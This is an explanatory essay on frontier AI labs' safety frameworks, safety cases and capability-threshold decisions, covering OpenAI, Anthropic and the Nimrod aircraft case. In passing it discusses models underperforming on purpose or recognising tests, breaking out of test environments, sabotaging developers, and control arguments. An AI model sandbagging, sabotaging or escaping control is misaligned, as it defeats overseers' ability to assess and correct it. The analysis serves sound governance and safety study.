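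At the High level, OpenAI requires stronger security in all three areas. For biology and cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misuse before release. A model with High cyber capability also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. At the Critical level, OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

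OpenAI's framework leaves out some dangers altogether. The company tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The capability must also be measurable, and the harm must be new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because it did not fit these criteria, so a model can no longer reach a threshold by being extraordinarily good at manipulating voters.

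The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but it exempts many smaller updates. If OpenAI shrinks or fine-tunes a model that it has already found to be below High, the new version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think it is significantly more capable. An update can also be outside the framework's scope if an existing report on safeguards covers its risks.

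Covered models go through automated tests. For each test, OpenAI chooses in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, then reviews the results. If the model stays below the chosen scores, the group may conclude that it is below the threshold and recommend no further action. The group can also ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model. Its finding is guided by the scores but also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

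This procedure has a few protections against false negatives. OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out more from it. If a model might be underperforming on purpose, testers must find a way around this or assume a cautious upper limit on its abilities. But the framework has no general rule on how much doubt should prevent an exemption.

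The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses, appoints the group's members and makes the final decision. Leadership can also decide without the group. A board committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

A model above High can be released once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This is a second open risk judgment, about the safeguards instead of the model. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company strengthened the requirements behind this phrase. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards say almost nothing about the level of assurance, so the framework is not much of a commitment. The framework's text largely supports this objection. OpenAI has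 to choose a measure of success for each safeguard and the level it must reach, but the framework doesn't say what that level should be.

The Critical level was even less finished. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In September 2026, it released GPT-6 Astra under the old thresholds. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days before the release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) set out the safeguards the company considered sufficient.

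OpenAI had already said in August that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this a rewrite. No new version appears to have come out by early December 2026. In May, OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to match its practices to new laws, but it said then that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

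Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works in a similar way. In the September 2025 version, the company defines "critical capability levels" and runs early-warning evaluations meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one. If a model reaches a relevant level, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. In the first version, from 2024, Google DeepMind also aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning.

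### Which clauses are lists and which are judgments

Most clauses in these policies combine a closed list with open judgment. The table sorts the main clauses by what decides the outcome. The first two come from older versions of Anthropic's policy. The compute and time limits no longer apply, but the exclusion of insiders probably still does, because Anthropic currently plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections.

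| Clause | Effect | Listed condition or judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024: less than four times the effective compute and six months of improvements | No new comprehensive assessment | Listed condition |
| Anthropic, 2025: sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | ASL-3 security need not stop them | Listed exclusion |
| Anthropic, now: not "significantly more capable" than models already analysed | No separate risk analysis at release | Judgment |
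| Anthropic, now: internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research | Risk Report must cover it | Listed condition |
| Anthropic, now: weapons thresholds | Decide whether stronger protections are called for | Judgment |
| Anthropic, now: AI research threshold | Decides whether a model counts as "highly capable" | Listed figures, applied to estimates |
| OpenAI: capability doesn't meet the criteria for tracking | No threshold applies | Listed criteria, applied by judgment |
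| OpenAI: smaller version of a model below High | Ordinarily no further safety measures | Listed condition, with an exception for judgment |
| OpenAI: test scores below the levels chosen in advance | Advisory group may find the model below the threshold | Listed scores, then judgment |
| OpenAI: safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Model may be released | Judgment |

The listed conditions mostly determine when a lab has to assess a model. Deciding whether the model is dangerous and whether its safeguards are good enough always requires judgment. Anthropic has made the timing depend more on judgment too, by replacing a compute threshold with "significantly more capable". An employee could once have found a missed assessment by checking the training records, but would now have to disagree with management about how much better the new model is.

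The figures in the AI research threshold give less certainty than they appear to, because Anthropic has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can measure directly. A precise condition still helps, because outsiders can at least see which estimate the decision depends on.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Both Anthropic and OpenAI let their competitors' behaviour affect what they require of themselves. Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful lab paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI argues that a rival's unsafe release would raise the baseline risk, which limits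 how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve.

OpenAI's adjustment clause allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in the same area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

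These conditions make the clause fairly strict, but rivals can also affect the outcome less conspicuously. In ordinary cases, the Safety Advisory Group considers "baseline risk from other deployments" as one factor in deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. It can give this factor weight without OpenAI publicly acknowledging that it has adjusted its standards.

Anthropic's commitments are in Appendix A of its policy and mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such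 models can make such an argument too, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, again delaying if necessary.

Suppose that two competitors have highly capable models and have published convincing arguments for their safety, while a third has a similar model and publishes almost nothing. Anthropic would not be in the lead and would lack strong evidence that all its competitors are careful, so neither of its commitments to delay would apply. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances too, but the policy would not require one.

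The two companies therefore put the burden of proof in opposite places. OpenAI must confirm that a rival is careless before it can use its adjustment clause, so its usual requirements stay in force when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic commits to delay only when it has good evidence that it is ahead or that its rivals are careful, so it may continue if it is unsure. Anthropic expects that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether one of the scenarios applies.

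Appendix A also includes a commitment that can only raise standards. If a competitor develops a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

Anthropic has extra rules for arguments based on marginal risk. If it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by what other developers are doing, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs in its Risk Report and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose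 the board, as well as from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

This is a real check, but someone has to decide when a role is major. The policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer its interpreter, so one of the two people who would otherwise approve the report may also decide whether it goes to the board.

Clauses like these can let a lab weaken its safeguards as its least careful rival does. OpenAI only has to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the developer that prompted the change. If every lab had the same clause, they could all end up with safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the least careful company with a comparable model, and could weaken them further if a less careful company appeared. OpenAI recognises this danger and says it requires stronger safeguards than the rival's to avoid a race to the bottom.

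Judging by marginal risk can also make a large danger look small to each company that contributes to it. If ten labs each had an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 9.6%. If one lab stopped, that figure would fall only to about 8.6%, so each could say that its decision makes little difference. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring the company to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution is limited, but acknowledging the risk doesn't oblige the company to stop.

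The strength of the objection depends on the kind of harm. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's refusals prevent little, and the case for adjusting them is strongest. But a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own model less likely to break out of a test environment or sabotage its developers' work. Those risks add up across labs, as in the example of the ten companies. OpenAI's clause doesn't separate the two kinds of harm, although the condition about overall risk should rule out most reductions in safeguards against a misbehaving model.

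Competitors have less influence on some of the thresholds themselves. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and for its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release can't bring a model back below either threshold, though it can weaken the case for strict safeguards.

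## How does a safety case argue that a system is safe enough?

A safety case is the most demanding kind of open risk judgment. The developer starts by presuming that its system is unsafe and has to write down every step from the evidence to the conclusion that it is safe. Anthropic asks for "a strong argument" about risk but doesn't specify its form, whereas engineers in nuclear power and aviation have had decades to work out what such an argument should look like.

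*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough", and the scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the system. The evidence includes test results and expert reports. The argument explains why the evidence shows that the system meets the objective. A developer who ran every recommended test would still have to make this argument.

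### A small case about cyberattacks

Suppose a lab wants to sell access to a new model and has to show that the model won't give hackers serious help. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a template for this situation, with the top claim that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk".

The lab first has to define "unacceptable". In a sketch meant only as an illustration, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The lab then describes the context, in which customers reach the model through the lab's servers and can't copy its weights. The lab also allows for a year of better prompts and add-on software, and for some further training. If improvements exceed that allowance, the lab has to write a new case.

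The template splits its top claim into two. The first is that the model wouldn't help attackers with conventional attacks even without safeguards, and the second is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. The first is an inability argument, and a simple version of it might need five claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The lab's list covers every conventional attack that could do serious harm | Review by outside security experts | The experts overlooked attacks on small suppliers |
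| 2. A model that could give serious help with a listed attack would pass at least one test | Comparison of the tests with real attacks | Real attackers do the hardest steps themselves and need help only with the rest |
| 3. The testers saw the model at its best | Records of prompts, tools and extra training | Hobbyists often find better prompts within weeks |
| 4. The model passed none of the tests | Scores and logs | The grading software missed partial successes |
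| 5. Users won't add enough ability to change the result while the case is in force | Forecasts from earlier models | New tools arrive sooner than expected |

The safety case starts with four claims: (1) any conventional attack that the model could seriously help with is on the list, (2) a model that could give such help would pass a test when performing at its best, (3) the testers saw the model at its best, and (4) it passed no tests. Together, these imply that the model can't give serious help with a conventional attack now. The fifth claim is that users won't be able to change that in time. The safety case needs all five claims. Without the third, for instance, the failed tests might only mean that the testers were bad at prompting.

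Barrett and colleagues use the term "defeater" for an objection to any part of a safety case. Some defeaters contradict a claim directly, as when a customer shows the model completing an attack. Others concern the quality of the evidence. For example, half of the test runs may have crashed, and the lab may have counted them as failures by the model. A defeater can also concern the inference from evidence to claim. The scores may be accurate, but the model may have failed only because testers gave it an hour for a task that a real attacker would let it work on for a week.

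Barrett and colleagues follow Assurance 2.0, a method from the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Until an objection to a claim, called a defeater, is resolved, that claim and every claim above it are unsupported, so a single unanswered objection to the test scores leaves the whole case unsupported. The developer can refute the objection, change the system or the argument, or record the objection as a residual doubt and openly accept the risk.

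Developers can't test for attacks that haven't been invented yet, so the safety case needs a different argument for them. In an example by Barrett and colleagues, the developer relies on a fast response. It will detect any new type of attack within a day, update the safety case within five days and take the model offline within one more, for a total of seven days if there are no delays between the steps. The developer then argues that no new type of attack has ever caused more than $1 billion in losses in the week after its detection, so an AI-enabled one won't either.

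This part of the case is easy to challenge. Staff may not follow the shutdown procedure under pressure. People carried out the past attacks, so those attacks may be a poor guide to how fast an AI could do damage. The developer also has to estimate the risk that its monitoring will miss an attack unlike previous ones. Barrett and colleagues admit that a convincing estimate may be impossible, and suggest putting more effort into making society resilient to attacks that get through.

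### When the model passes a test

A lab that makes an inability argument doesn't have to predict how well its model's refusals will hold up against jailbreaks, but the argument works only until the model acquires the dangerous capability.

Suppose the next version passes one of the tests by breaking into a simulated company network. The fourth claim is now false, and better evidence for the other four can't support the conclusion without it. The lab might reply that the test was too easy because nobody was defending the network, and replace it with a harder one. The lab may be right, since a test that is too easy produces false positives. But a lab that makes its tests harder whenever a model passes will never find a model dangerous. A reviewer should ask what the lab said, before it saw the result, about what a pass would mean.

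If the test was fair, the lab needs a different kind of case. It can argue that its safeguards will stop a capable model from causing harm, which researchers call a control argument, or that the model is trustworthy enough not to use its abilities harmfully. For misuse by hackers, a control argument would need evidence on how often people get past the refusals, how quickly monitoring catches them and how well the lab protects the weights, and the old test results provide almost none of this evidence.

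In 2025, Barrett and colleagues thought inability arguments might be adequate for the models of the time. OpenAI has since classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, so nobody could honestly make the case in the table for that model.

Even before that point, a model's failure on a test is weaker evidence than a success, because the model may have had poor tools or recognised that it was being tested.

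### How doubts add up

Suppose the lab is 95% confident in each of its five claims. If the claims are independent, the probability that all of them hold is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77.

The argument then has nearly a one in four chance of failing somewhere. If it fails, the model might still be harmless, but the lab would not have shown that. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, the lab would need to be about 99% confident in every claim.

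Barrett and colleagues did this calculation for the seven-day response plan, which has seven components once assumptions such as the absence of delays are included. Each component needs a confidence of about 99.3% for the whole plan to reach 95%. When they instead used confidence in the evidence ranging from 60% to 90%, overall confidence in the plan was 20%. The plan is only a small part of a full safety case.

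Even 95% confidence may be far too low. Suppose the lab is 95% confident that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below the limit of one in ten million. Suppose also that if its argument is wrong, the true chance is one in a thousand. The 5% chance of error then contributes 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000, and this contribution alone is 500 times the limit. For very severe harms, the chance that the argument is wrong can matter much more than the risk estimated in the argument.

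The combined probability changes if the claims share a source of evidence. At one extreme, all five depend entirely on one evaluation team's work, so they are all true if the team did its job and all false if it didn't. The probability that all five hold is then 0.95, higher than before. At the other extreme, no two claims are ever false together, and the probability is 1 − (5 × 0.05) = 0.75. A shared source can therefore raise the combined probability, but only if the 95% is right, and one undetected mistake by that team would undermine all five claims.

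Shared methods weaken a safety case more when a lab uses several pieces of evidence to support the same claim. Suppose that after one round of tests the lab is 80% sure that its model lacks a certain hacking skill. It orders a second round, which a model without the skill would fail 95% of the time. If the second team works independently and would detect the skill in 80% of the cases where the first team missed it, the lab's confidence rises to 95% when the model fails again. If the second team reuses the first team's prompts and tools, it might detect only 10% of those cases, and the same result raises confidence to 81%.

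Barrett and colleagues point out that the parts of the response plan could share a budget, staff and research, and that multiplying their probabilities doesn't account for this. More complicated statistical methods can represent such links, but they need more inputs, and most of those would be guesses too.

Many safety engineers distrust such numbers. In interviews with 19 practitioners, cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 viewed quantitative confidence negatively and only one viewed it positively. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves advise using their totals to compare arguments or find weak points, not as absolute measures. One reason is that a more thorough case can score worse. If the lab adds a sixth claim that it had previously taken for granted, its total falls from 0.77 to 0.74.

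Barrett and colleagues still recommend that developers assess confidence systematically, because doing so exposes weak points even when the final number is unreliable. They also want common guidelines for these assessments and outside experts to challenge the case. To make the estimates reproducible, they suggest having language models act as a panel of experts who give probabilities, discuss them and revise them. Reproducibility is useful to a reviewer, but models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement should be given little weight.

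### From design rules to safety cases

Older industries adopted safety cases partly because they were dissatisfied with design rules. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to show that a product was safe by following prescribed rules of this kind. According to Buhl and colleagues, after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules didn't encourage companies to examine the safety of the whole system. An operator could comply with every rule on pipes and valves without asking how a fire might spread between parts of the plant.

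Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Britain required them for offshore oil and gas in 1992, four years after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Operators could not run an installation until the regulator had accepted its safety case.

British regulation in these industries uses an open standard, under which risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator has to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For example, it would have to fit a cheap valve that prevents a likely leak, but would not have to rebuild the platform to prevent a very unlikely one.

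The military safety case regime came later, in 2002, according to *The folly of 'paper safety'* by the consultancy Risktec. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in a standard diagram format that Feakins and colleagues also use.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do. It is hard to measure how much safer they have made people, because major accidents are rare and regulators don't run experiments in which only some oil platforms need a safety case.

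### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown for over 30 years. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the case between April 2001 and March 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. It cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The case's main claim was that the aircraft was acceptably safe to operate and maintain.

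On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped during air-to-air refuelling and reached a duct carrying very hot air. The duct's position was a design fault dating from 1969, and a later modification for in-flight refuelling had added to the risk, according to a press report archived by News Sniffer, *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*.

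The government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate, and he published his review in October 2009. He found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work, but its representatives gave the Ministry the impression that they had finished the job. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading BAE's reports. Under Assurance 2.0, those open hazards would have left the top claim unsupported.

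Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", in an extract reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, and held BAE substantially responsible. He concluded that a careful case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of the aircraft. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* names the duct and the refuelling modification among the dangers the safety case should have caught.

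In his view, the work was undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for so long. Those years of flying were evidence of safety, but they couldn't rule out a rare combination of leaking fuel and a hot pipe. People who already believed the aircraft was safe had little reason to look for such a combination, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

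Haddon-Cave also blamed the wider organisation. The Independent reported that he named ten people and found that the Ministry had sacrificed safety to save money. A better form of argument would not have prevented that, but a requirement to close every hazard before sign-off would have made the shortcuts harder to hide.

### Confirmation bias and three replies

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argued in 2011 that the form of a safety case encourages this kind of failure. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to read ambiguous evidence in its favour. Engineers already try to build safe systems, so a safety team adds most by trying to show that the system is unsafe. Feakins and colleagues discuss a similar complaint about frontier AI from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He thinks that writing safety cases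 makes researchers reason worse, and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence.

One reply is to have someone else attack the case. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, in which the biases of the two lawyers partly cancel out. The people who wrote the case first look for flaws themselves, for instance by imagining that it has failed and asking why. Colleagues who did not work on it look next, followed by outside reviewers. Outsiders reviewing a missile defence system discovered that it could launch by accident, partly, according to one participant, because they had no strong wish to confirm that it was safe. The Nimrod also had an independent adviser, but independence achieves little if the reviewer doesn't read the case or can't withhold approval.

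Another reply is to record every objection and how it was handled. A later reader could then see which doubts the authors had dismissed and why, though the record wouldn't remove anyone's bias. In the Nimrod case, even a reader who knew nothing about aircraft could have counted the open hazards and seen that the work was unfinished.

The third, and the closest to what Leveson wanted, is to argue the case for danger first. Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with short, easily understood "Risk Cases" that organisations would write for themselves. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. Some AI researchers have since suggested that reviewers read a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the idea's inventors meant it as a replacement, but that is hardly a reason against using both. The Nimrod had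 flown for 30 years without incident, and a new model has no such record, so a frontier lab has even less excuse than the Nimrod's engineers for assuming safety.

### Should frontier labs use them?

Buhl and colleagues favor safety cases, largely because the alternatives leave too many assumptions unstated. When a lab reports that a model is below a capability threshold, it assumes that models below the threshold are safe enough. In a safety case, the lab would have to defend that assumption as well as the test results, so an outsider could challenge the threshold itself.

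They also value the flexibility of a standard, which lets a developer choose the evidence that suits a new system and explain why it is sufficient. Someone competent then has to judge each explanation. Buhl and colleagues accept that developers and regulators still lack the capacity to do this, and that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for models with much more dangerous abilities.

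Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. In older industries, engineers work on a safety case from the start of a system's design until they retire the system. The AI versions mostly concern a finished model that is about to go on sale. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices that engineers made throughout its design, not simply because test planes didn't crash. If AI researchers don't adopt the older industries' methods, they can't cite those industries' safety record as a reason to use safety cases.

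Feakins and colleagues also make some narrower criticisms. They point out that the cyber template that Barrett and colleagues later expanded gave evidence for its claim about new kinds of attack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. They also oppose a proposal to turn successful arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case is meant to fit the particular system.

One proposed way to argue that a system is safe enough is to trace each hazard through the life of the model. For biological weapons, a developer would start with the dangerous information in the training data. If it couldn't remove all of that information, it would train the model to refuse, add further safeguards because refusals are unreliable, and name the person who accepts the remaining risk. This record would be more useful than a list of tests the model failed, particularly once the model is so capable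 that the developer can no longer argue it is unable to cause harm.

The comparison with aviation supports through-life safety cases less than Feakins and colleagues suggest. Engineers know fairly well which design choices make an engine less likely to break up, but nobody knows with similar confidence which training choices make a model less likely to deceive its developers. A through-life case could therefore document many careful decisions without showing that they were enough. Feakins and colleagues also propose applying the principle of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable when the possible harm is human extinction, whose severity would seem infinite. But it is hard to see what cost would be grossly disproportionate to avoiding an infinite harm.

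### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI has moved towards one of the York group's demands by asking for safety arguments during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. Full safety cases remain an "aspirational north star" for OpenAI, which doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

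The documents should cover how the lab prevents the model from learning bad behaviour in training, confines it and monitors it, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A colleague then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and separately assessing the risk, and the training team has to respond. This puts two of the replies to Leveson into practice. Senior reviewers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the training run. Auditors should get enough access to check whether the argument is valid.

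The guidelines also include a fixed rule that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert about it within a set time, so nobody has to convince others that the alert matters. If someone finds a flaw that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI wants a plan ready for pausing every run that depends on that safety case.

OpenAI was already putting the recommendations into practice and expected to revise them, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. At about the same time, the company paused training of its newest model after a growing number of reports that AI agents were getting into sensitive systems and behaving unexpectedly.

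The veto and the dissent report depend on employees who feel free to object. Within weeks of publishing the guidelines, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny wrongdoing and write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They urge OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors within the company. The letter gives only one side of the dispute, but if employees are afraid to speak, the next dissent report may considerably understate the risks.

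## What did labs do when they could not rule out a dangerous capability?

An inability argument gets weaker as a model approaches a capability threshold, because tests no longer clearly show which side of it the model is on. Anthropic and OpenAI have said publicly that they reached this point. In 2025, Anthropic could not show that Claude Opus 4 was too weak to help people make biological weapons. In February 2026, it had trouble showing that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the work of a junior AI researcher. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its next model, Astra, could break into well-protected computer systems unaided.

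"Cannot rule out" is a strict standard if a lab takes it literally. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is over a threshold. The model doesn't need stronger safeguards if the rule covers only models that are probably over the threshold, but it does if the rule applies unless the lab can rule that out. The second rule puts the burden of proof on the lab. Someone still has to decide how small the chance must be before it counts as ruled out, and in all three cases the lab decided that for itself.

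### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model Anthropic released with its ASL-3 safeguards. A model reached the relevant threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

No lab can directly test whether a novice could build a weapon with a model's help, so Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 tasks that resemble parts of the work and had outside experts try to get dangerous help from it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better on some of these tasks than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Some of the experts said it performed differently in kind from any model they had tested. These results did not prove that a novice could build a weapon with its help, and Anthropic was still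 studying the question when it released the model.

*Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that Anthropic's existing policy required the higher safeguards if a model had reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below". The second condition applied to Opus 4. Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time under the older ASL-2 safeguards because its improvements were modest and left it well short of the threshold.

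The decision on Opus 4 was easier than it may look, because Anthropic had mostly made it in advance. After testing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not yet found that they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready and to start learning where they went wrong. Opus 4 is therefore an example of a lab acting on doubt when the safeguards were already built, and it is weaker evidence of what a lab would do if they weren't.

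The new safeguards included classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Vetted customers could get exemptions from some of these blocks for legitimate research. Anthropic also offered rewards for reports of jailbreaks and introduced more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which would slow the theft of a model's weights because they are large.

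Anthropic's standard was that the model be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability, and the company wrote that it believed it had met this standard. Testers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic said it had identified fixes. The standard sets no maximum number of jailbreaks. Anthropic also had to rule out the need for the stricter ASL-4 safeguards. It did so firmly, though it was unsure whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold below that.

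Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. This limited the consequences of a false positive, and probably made it easier to apply the protections without first establishing that the model had reached the threshold.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the junior researcher

The doubts about Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were about their ability to automate AI research. A model crossed Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Anthropic worried that such a model could speed up AI progress until the company's methods for assessing and reducing risk no longer worked.

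Anthropic had built tests to rule out that a model could replace a junior researcher. Failing most of a junior researcher's tasks showed that a model couldn't, but passing them didn't prove that it could, so the tests were useful only as long as models failed them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card*, Opus 4.6 scored 0.61 on a set of small research projects, where a score below 0.60 would have ruled the capability out. Opus 4.5 had also scored just above 0.60. In another test, Opus 4.6 made a piece of code run 427 times faster with the help of experimental supporting software. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster.

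Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests no longer gave useful evidence, and based its finding about Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether three months of improvements to the software around the model could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do the job.

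Anthropic contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the final result as 0 out of 16. Anthropic had reason to ask, because some of the five had given other answers that fitted poorly with their first one, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks. But a follow-up limited to these five could only lower the count, and it could not show whether any of the other eleven had also misunderstood the question. Elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic wrote that some respondents thought the model would already meet the threshold with powerful enough supporting software, which is hard to reconcile with the final result.

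METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the same survey in April 2026, after Anthropic had used it again in a wider risk report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that one of the five respondents had never directly said that the model was below the threshold. It also objected to the answer options. The lowest was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an answer from someone who saw a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher would have counted as evidence that it couldn't. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%.

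The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was a main input for deciding whether the model needed ASL-4, and the key question appeared under a label about capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR had found in earlier experiments that software developers are poor judges of how AI affects their own work. METR also questioned the threshold, because AI could speed up progress enormously without fully replacing anyone if it ran every experiment and people only chose the direction of research.

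METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Its reasons included its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating an important field of research. Without this outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but some of the best evidence for it came from public use, which a lab can't observe before deciding whether a release is safe. METR's review was also not fully independent, since Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though Anthropic requested no redactions.

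Anthropic called the case for ruling out the capability "more tenuous than for any previous model" and wrote that it was unclear how close the model was to the threshold. In February 2026, it said on its policy page that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic did most of what its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. For a model past the threshold, the policy required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and an affirmative case that identified the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explained how the developer had reduced them. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write a report that met the requirement for an affirmative case for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 argued that the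 risk of the model sabotaging its users or developers was "very low but not negligible".

This was a sensible way to treat an argument that Anthropic itself didn't fully trust. Even if the survey was wrong, the main safeguards for a model over the threshold were in place. But Anthropic could do this only because the missing safeguard was a document. At the next threshold for AI research, its policy called for security strong enough to keep foreign governments from stealing the model's weights, and no company could add that in the weeks before a launch.

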